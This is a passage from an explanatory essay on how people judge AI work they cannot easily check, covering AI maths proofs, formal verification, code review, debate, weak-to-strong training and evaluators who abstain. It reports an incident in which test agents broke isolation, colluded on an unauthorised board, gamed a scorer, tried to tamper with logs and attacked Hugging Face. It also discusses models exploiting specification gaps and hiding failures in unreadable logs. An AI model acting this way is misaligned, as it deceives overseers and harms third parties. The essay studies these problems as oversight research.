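AI reviewers can also miss errors. Nie and colleagues gave their checking software 11 OpenAI preprints, and it found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. Liu, who helped to develop the software, describes a number theory manuscript in which it found an error after twelve rounds of review by leading models had found none.

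Some of the most prominent AI results have so far withstood scrutiny. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They found no confirmed, unresolved substantive error in any main result, though one reviewer wanted major revisions to a chapter. The assessments varied in depth, and some checked only part of what a proof relied on.

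Critics said several of these results were less original than they seemed. One of them, on how tightly balls can fill a box in 1,000 dimensions, depends on an argument that the manuscript presents as its own. The argument had first appeared in a 2016 paper, and one of that paper's authors recognised it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, part of a well-known collection of mathematical questions. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, and the company soon backed down, The Decoder reported. In both cases, an argument looked new to people who had not seen it before. Evaluators with gaps in their reading can easily overrate an AI system that has read far more than they have.

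### Working out what 1,200 agents wanted

A referee can check whether each line of a proof follows from the last. When agents act for days, evaluators often also need to know why the agents did something, because the reason affects what they are likely to do next.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI to form their own understanding of the agents' behaviour, according to the opening of their report, reprinted by beSpacific (2026). Human cases offered little guidance, because people who conspire usually know each other,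 want money or recognition, and need sleep.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators inferred the agents mainly wanted to understand how the software that scored the test worked. OpenAI had given the more obvious explanation, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

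The order of events supports them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that only wanted answers would have had little reason to continue for so long, but agents that wanted their cheats to count would have needed to know how the scorer decided. The two explanations also call for different precautions. Hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants to steal them, but it might only increase the interest of an agent that is trying to find out how it will be scored.

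This is good evidence of what the agents were working towards, but weaker evidence of their motives. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take one person about 194 hours, so the investigators must have relied heavily on samples or software. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An investigator reading a human suspect's diary knows from experience how people lie about themselves, but has no comparable experience with agents. The reasons an agent writes down may also not be what produced its behaviour.

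A single motive may not fit all the agents. About 500 of them did not join the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report quoted an extract in which one of them called another agent's activity malicious and then refused to take part. Even if the 700 who joined had the same aim, readers cannot tell from the messages whether each agent arrived at it independently or picked it up from the board.

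The investigation was also limited in scope. It focused mostly on the week from 7 to 13 July and depended on OpenAI for access, on terms that the same commenter criticised as extremely restrictive. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR had earlier urged companies to find out both which motives lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators can learn little about the role of training and deployment from records of what agents wrote and did. That would take experiments on the training itself.

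### How users supervise agents

Most people who supervise agents have no team of investigators and may think about an action for only a few seconds. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent, in early 2026. New users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, as summarised in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

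People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more. Someone who has given an agent blanket approval can stop it only by interrupting, whereas someone who has to approve each action can refuse. Experienced users seem to move from checking every step to watching for trouble, much like the experienced operators in the robot exploration study.

The figures do not establish that experienced users supervise better. Anthropic did not follow the same people from novice to expert in a controlled way, and people who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start. They may also set it different tasks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026) points out that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the change may just be users adjusting that setting to their preferences. The interruption rate also doesn't show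 how many interruptions were justified or how many problems users missed. Someone with 750 sessions has experience of the agent, but may still not know whether an unfamiliar kind of database design will hold up.

Requiring approval for every action is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A developer who later used these clicks as training data would be counting them as favourable judgements of actions that people had not examined closely.

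Anthropic concluded that users gave the agent less freedom than it could handle. Its evidence included METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But at that success rate, users who hand over such tasks need to be able to tell whether the agent succeeded. In practice, most turns were much shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These long turns give an agent the most room to get into situations its user has never faced.

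### Which disputes have an answer

In Go, physics and mathematics, people could find out they were wrong without relying on opinion. The game had a winner, the calculation had a correct value even when the answer key was wrong, and a counterexample refutes a false claim no matter who believed it. Evaluators can learn from such mistakes because they eventually get feedback.

There may be a fact about what motivated the agents, but nobody has a way to check it. Originality is partly a matter of degree. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent". Whether a borrowed idea deserves a citation or disqualifies a claim of discovery depends on the customs of the field.

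Some judgements have no agreed standard. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists share an understanding of what makes a problem interesting, but are far from a consensus. When they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents focused on details that a person might find uninteresting. They take this as a sign that agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems, though they acknowledge that they cannot quantify it and that other researchers may have had different experiences. They may well be right, but an agent that had found a fruitful subject no physicist had thought of might also seem to focus on uninteresting details. Years of further work could show whether the subject led anywhere, but not whether physicists ought to have cared about it.

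### The argument that values can fail too

All the mistakes described so far were mistakes of knowledge. The Go commentators wanted AlphaGo to play well and did not know that it had. Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), argues that people's values may be just as unreliable in new situations. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning systems tend to go wrong when situations differ from those they learned in, and when someone deliberately searches for inputs that fool them.
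2. There seems to be no reason to expect that the way people value things is free of these weaknesses.
3. AI systems could expose the weaknesses even while trying to help. They might give people so much power, so quickly, that moral development cannot keep up. They might also invent options that are as hard to resist as an addictive video game, only more so.
4. People's approval may therefore be a poor guide in such situations, and an AI system that does what they approve of could do harm.

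The first premise is well supported, and the drone that flew at trees is one example. The second rests on an analogy. In another essay, quoted on the *Human safety problem* page of Issa Rice's wiki, Dai compares a person to a badly designed AI that has passed tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". But unlike a system that is trained once and then left alone, people continue to argue, notice contradictions and change their minds, and many values have survived large changes in how people live. Having no reason to think values are robust is not itself evidence that they are fragile.

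Training tends to favour whatever people overrate, which gives some support to the third premise. The tendency is the same whether they overrate something because they have the facts wrong or because it appeals to them in a way they would later regret.

The argument also requires a sense in which values can be wrong. Label error does not provide one, because knowing all the facts would not settle the railway manager's question. One could instead compare the manager's verdict with the one they would reach after long reflection. That works if they would reach much the same verdict regardless of the order of the arguments or who presents them. If two equally careful managers ended up with opposite views, it would be hard to say which had made an error.

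One reply is that people do not have to act on their first reaction. They can take time, look at a case from several sides and talk to others, possibly with help from AI. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled* proposes preparing AI systems to reason about complex, high-stakes philosophical questions, so that people who rely on them become wiser. Deliberation is a good answer to the worry that moral development is too slow, if people can wait.

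Deliberation is a weaker answer to the rest of Dai's argument, because it exposes people to new arguments, and an AI system could produce some that are persuasive but wrong. Dai's second problem is that some people will deliberately use AI to change others' values. It is easy to measure whether an attempt has worked, so a system can learn to manipulate people well. A defence is harder to train, because it has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. People could protect themselves by refusing all outside contact, but they would lose the discussions that help them think better.

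Others would keep options open by avoiding steps that are hard to undo until people understand the new situation better. This requires less agreement about values, because people can disagree about a goal and still agree not to rule it out yet. The railway manager could run the new timetable for a year and keep the old trains in working order. But people still have to judge which options are worth preserving, and some options disappear while they wait. By the end of the year, villagers who lost their last train home may have changed jobs, moved away or got used to life without it, so although the manager could bring the old timetable back, few people might ask for it.

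## Ways to get reliable judgements in unfamiliar situations

Developers can try to improve evaluators' judgements by giving them the experience they lack or by helping them while they judge. They can also avoid the judgements that people make badly, by using automatic checks or by asking only about familiar cases. Which of these methods works depends on why the evaluator would misjudge.

### Practising recoveries

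The drone pilot had little practice in front of tree trunks because good pilots stay away from them. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by adding a random disturbance to each of the supervisor's commands before the system carries it out, so the supervisor constantly has to correct small errors while doing the task. The learner trains on the commands the supervisor gave, without the disturbances. The supervisor stays in control and sees the effect of every correction, which someone labelling a recording cannot do even with slow replay and a direction line.

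The disturbances should resemble the mistakes that the finished learner will make. Nobody knows these in advance, so DART estimates them in rounds:

1. The supervisor gives a batch of demonstrations, with little or no disturbance at first.
2. A learner trains on them.
3. The system compares the learner's commands with the supervisor's in the recorded states, and shapes the disturbance to match the differences.
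4. It scales the disturbance up to the error that the developer expects from the finished learner.
5. The supervisor gives another batch with the new disturbance, and a new learner trains on all the data. Steps 3 to 5 can then repeat.

For a single command, such as sideways speed, this amounts to

variance of disturbance = k × average of (learner's command − supervisor's command)²

where k is the developer's guess at how much larger the squared error will be once the learner acts alone. If the commands typically differ by 0.1 metres per second and k is 3, the typical disturbance is 0.1 × √3, or 0.17 metres per second. When there are several commands, the disturbance is largest in the ones the learner copies worst.

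In simulation, with a trained policy as the supervisor, DART matched DAgger on four walking and running tasks. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid body, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. Disturbing the supervisor reduced its performance by 5%, whereas the learners that DAgger put in control during training scored over 80% less than the supervisor. Disturbing the supervisor equally in every direction worked poorly.

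Four people with experience of robotics then taught a real robot to push food packages aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more by each of three methods. The robots succeeded 49% of the time after ordinary demonstrations, 79% with k = 3 and 72% with k = 6. With 20 trials for each person's robot, the gain over ordinary demonstrations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 79% and 72% could easily be. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger disturbance, k = 6, may have been too much for the supervisors. Their theory assumes that disturbances do not change how the supervisor steers, which they acknowledge may not hold for people.

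The experiment measured how well the robots learned, not whether the people became better judges. It also didn't compare DART with retrospective labelling by the same people. A later method, *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), combines the same idea with more flexible policies.

DART only reaches states near the supervisor's usual path. Its disturbances are as likely to push a drone left as right, so they partly cancel out, whereas a learner's own mistakes may all push the same way. If nobody corrected them, 100 random pushes of one centimetre would typically move the drone about 10 centimetres, while 100 pushes in the same direction would move it a metre. To practise in front of a tree trunk, the pilot would have to start there, preferably in a simulator. Someone also has to know which situations to practise. The airline pilots who trained with unpredictable failures did better in a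 new emergency only when it involved the principle they had practised.

### Learning from the system's own play

If an AI system has gone beyond human practice, people may not know which situations are worth practising, but the system's own behaviour can supply examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself.

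They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game and chooses one. The researchers looked for a direction v that was more strongly present in the chosen continuation than in a rejected one at every move:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are lists of numbers describing the network's activity in the chosen and rejected continuations, and the dot product measures how strongly v is present in each. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they chose the simplest, meaning the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value.

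Many of the resulting concepts were useless or already known. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether examples of a concept helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. In one puzzle, most players would continue attacking the opponent's king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

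Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. Everyone improved, though one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these counts. The gain would still be statistically significant.

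It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just learned to look for stranger moves than usual, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared concept examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The groups of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept.

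In the last stage, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but did not choose it, according to a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Some of the chess specialists also thought of a good plan and rejected it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, but rejected the right pawn move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or require more examples. People may therefore need a lot of practice before they trust an unfamiliar idea enough to approve of it.

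This approach also depends on the system being right. AlphaZero's wins prove its strength, but if evaluators study the methods of a system whose quality is still in doubt, they may learn to approve of its mistakes. The search for AlphaZero's concepts kept only those that another program could learn from a few examples, and evaluators may have the most trouble with the concepts it excluded.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

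When a task has a precise standard of success, a program can often check whether the result meets it. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it then doesn't matter if an AI system makes up nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects it and the system has to try again.

In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI system Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. At one line per second, a person would need about 450 eight-hour days to read the proof. But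 the checker has already verified the steps, so a person only has to confirm that the final statement, including the definitions it uses, is Fermat's theorem. That is easy by comparison, because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

Software rarely has such a clear standard. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs grew out of existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, an automatic process turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved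 that the program would not fail on any input up to a size limit. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

A proof of this kind covers rare failures that someone testing a program would probably never see. A ten-byte input can take about 10²⁴ forms, far too many to test one by one. But the guarantee covers only what is in the proven statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits: 239 ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check.

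A program can run without crashing and still give wrong results, as when a payroll program pays everyone twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults logic bugs, cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To catch them, someone has to know the rules and write them down.

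### Whether the statement means what people intended

In *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), two employees of the verification company Runtime Verification explain that a proof checker cannot check whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the formal statement, called the specification, expresses what people want. Their company sells expertise in both, but their examples support the point regardless of that interest.

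One example starts from the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system translated the claim into Lean and added that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean's checker would accept a proof of the false claim. A reader has to notice this small addition to see that the theorem is worthless.

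Such mistakes seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% of the total were faithful to the original, so about a third of the accepted statements meant something else. In another test, Claude had to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. It essentially gave the textbook description of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

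Anthropic's software project avoids part of this problem because its proofs are about the compiled programs themselves, not about an AI system's description of them. It also took the statements to be proved from tests that developers already used. That was possible because "does not crash" means much the same for every program, whereas there is no ready-made statement of what makes a railway timetable good.

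A specification lets people judge one statement in advance, taking weeks if they need to, instead of judging thousands of results, perhaps in a hurry. This removes much of the error due to fatigue and haste. But to write a specification for an unfamiliar situation, people have to foresee what could go wrong, which is hard without experience of it. If they leave something out, every check against the specification will miss it, and a system trained against the specification may learn to exploit the omission.

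### Code that passes its tests

Tests are a weaker check than proofs, because they cover only selected cases, but they are much more common. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared them with human review of AI-written code. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and about 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the people who had originally done the tasks. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts, one per task, and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that the four that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of extra work on average, mostly because of missing tests, missing documentation or untidy code.

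METR's staff did not maintain these projects, and their standards may have differed from the maintainers'. In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects review 296 code changes by AI agents, without telling them who had written the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows that reviews of the same code can be inconsistent or that standards had changed.

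METR therefore measured the AI results relative to that 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem. Good changes rarely failed the tests. Among the changes that failed, maintainers found a good one for only 1 of 27 problems.

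The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers knew their projects well, so the comparison shows what tests leave out when judgement is fairly good. It does not show what tests would leave out when nobody knows what to look for, but there is little reason to expect them to be more complete then.

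When good results are easy to recognise, developers can measure outcomes instead of writing tests. AlphaGo's developers did this by recording who won. Measuring outcomes has the same limits as trying out an output.

### Help from AI critics and debaters

When no check covers everything that matters, people still have to judge, but AI systems can help them. An evaluator who would never have thought of an objection may see that it is right once an AI system has raised it. In an early experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave people a language model's criticisms of summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with this help than without it.

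A critic can also mislead people by raising false objections. Debate tries to solve this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people answer questions about stories they could not read. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. People who judged debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. But an earlier study by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, found no benefit.

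*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is closer to practice, because the participants held strong views on the subjects debated, such as COVID-19. Their judgements of factual claims were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a conversation with a single AI adviser.

None of these experiments tested people who lacked experience of a situation. Khan's judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Quotations would help an evaluator who had not seen the installation log with the hidden error messages, but they would be less help to a pilot who can see the tree trunk but does not know how hard the drone can turn.

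The benefit of giving an evaluator a helper, such as an AI critic, depends partly on whether the two miss the same faults. Suppose the evaluator misses 40% of serious faults, the critic misses 25%, and the evaluator accepts every correct objection the critic raises. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%. If the critic misses only faults that the evaluator also misses, together they miss 25%.

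Helpers and evaluators may well share many gaps, because AI systems learn largely from what people have written, and people have written little about situations that nobody has been in. AI systems can also share gaps with one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. For example, twelve rounds of review by leading models missed the error in the number theory manuscript that Liu described. If each round had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,000 times. Either the error was extremely hard to see or the reviews kept failing in the same way.

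An AI critic is most useful when its experience differs from the evaluator's. A critic that has run thousands of simulated approaches to a tree could tell a pilot something that a second pilot could not. The critic does not always need to be able to do the task itself, since the teacher models in on-policy distillation could find errors in solutions that they could not finish.

People can also break a task into parts and judge each one separately, as a referee does when checking a long proof line by line. This makes the work easier without requiring any new experience. It works best when good parts guarantee a good whole, as in a proof. It can miss problems in a train timetable, where each departure may look reasonable even though the timetable as a whole leaves villages without their last trains.

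### Labelling only the familiar cases

Developers can leave unfamiliar states unlabelled instead of trying to improve the labels there. People then judge only the states they know well, and the learner or reward model has to extend their judgements to the rest. In the earlier example, where labels in unfamiliar states are wrong 30% of the time, this would help if the learner's predictions in those states were wrong less often than that.

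*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model trained only on labelled solutions to easier mathematics problems could judge solutions to harder ones. The reward model could pick out better solutions to the harder problems, and using it to train a language model improved that model's performance on them.

Weak-to-strong training asks whether a capable learner can do better than a supervisor who makes mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a small language model play the part of the human supervisor and label data for a much larger one. They measured success as

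share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15/30, or half of the gap.

GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks after training on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an adjustment that let it favour its own confident answers. The results were weakest for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task closest to training a reward model on human judgement. On that task, ordinary training usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weaker model and the stronger model trained on correct labels.

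These models are old, but newer ones do not remove the main difficulty. Burns and colleagues pointed out that future systems may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors, because human writing is full of human errors. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor gains more when its knowledge complements the supervisor's, so a model that shares its evaluators' gaps in knowledge may gain little.

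Coding agents offer some indirect evidence on more recent models, since developers train them heavily on tasks that a program can score. If good habits carried over to qualities the tests don't measure, code that passed its tests should also have been better in other ways. In METR's small comparison, attempts that passed had missing documentation, missing tests and formatting problems about as often as attempts that failed, though only four had passed. METR's later study is more hopeful, because most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests did not measure. Overall, maintainers' verdicts seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but this trend was weak and largely disappeared when METR looked only at the best model of each period. Neither study can show whether good habits carried over from training on test scores, because developers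 may also have trained these models on human judgements of code quality.

Success is hard to confirm because researchers need the right answers to calculate the recovered gap. In experiments, they know these answers and hide them from the supervisor. When nobody can label reliably, they can't calculate the student's true score or the ceiling.

If people judge familiar cases correctly, their labels cannot show whether a learner has learned to do what is good or to do what its evaluators would approve of. Both rules fit every label, however many there are, and differ only in cases that people misjudge, which developers have left out of training. Later outcomes may still reveal a failure. Developers can also test the learner on cases that are unfamiliar to some evaluators but familiar to others, to see whether it agrees with the people who know. A learner that passes has shown that it can go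 beyond some people's experience, which makes it more plausible, but not certain, that it can go beyond everyone's.

### When evaluators should answer "cannot tell"

Labelling only familiar cases requires someone to decide which cases those are. Evaluators can do part of this themselves if they may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label does damage c and a missing one does damage m. An evaluator whose answer is right with probability p should decline when

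(1 − p) × c > m

If a wrong label does ten times as much damage as a missing one, evaluators should decline to label a case whenever they are less than 90% likely to be right. If it does only twice as much damage, the threshold is 50%.

The rule works only if people know roughly how likely they are to be right. The physicians who stayed fairly confident while getting nearly all the harder cases wrong would often have answered anyway. Developers should therefore also look for warning signs that do not depend on confidence, such as disagreement between evaluators or an evaluator's report that a case is unusual.

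When an evaluator declines to judge a case, the developer needs to know why, which a single "cannot tell" button would not show. An evaluator who could not see enough needs a better view or a fuller log. One who found the case too difficult needs more time or an AI critic. One who has never met such a case could practise or pass it to someone with that experience. None of these remedies helps an evaluator who knows what will happen but not whether it is good, and the developer then has to find out who should decide.

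Reliable judgements also depend on how training treats behaviour that evaluators cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues removed pairs of clips that people could not compare, so the reward model had to estimate their value without those comparisons. If such estimates are too high, the learner may drift towards behaviour that nobody can judge. Suppose evaluators give −5 to an installation they can see has failed, and decline to rate one when they cannot follow its log. If training counts the missing rating as 0, a software assistant that fails an installation gains 5 points by making the log unreadable. Counting it as −5 removes that incentive, but also penalises good behaviour that people do not yet understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

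A cautious compromise is to lower the predicted reward in proportion to its uncertainty and restore it when better evidence arrives. The learner can still be rewarded for unfamiliar behaviour if it makes that behaviour easy to check. But the uncertainty estimate has to include doubts about the evaluators, which disagreement among reward models does not measure.

A system already in use cannot wait for better evidence before acting. When its supervisor cannot tell whether an action is right, the system should generally do something that keeps other options open, such as taking a smaller step, testing on a copy of the data or pausing. Pausing is not always safe. Waymo's stopped taxis blocked junctions, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe fallback for each kind of situation in advance.

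The table matches each approach with the errors it can correct.

| Approach | Cause of error it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with disturbances (DART) | Little experience of recoveries; no feedback while labelling | States far from the supervisor's usual path |
| Learning the system's concepts | Little experience of the system's methods | Concepts that people cannot learn; systems that are wrong |
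| Proof checkers and tests | Difficulty, fatigue and inconsistency | Requirements that nobody thought to write down |
| Measured outcomes | Wrong predictions about results | Results that are late, rare or dangerous |
| AI critics and debate | Missing information; difficulty | Gaps that helper and evaluator share |
| Breaking tasks into parts | Difficulty | Problems in how the parts fit together |
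| Labelling only familiar cases | Bad labels in unfamiliar states | Nobody can confirm that the learner generalises correctly |
| Answering "cannot tell" | Guesses that training treats as knowledge | Evaluators who do not notice that they are guessing |
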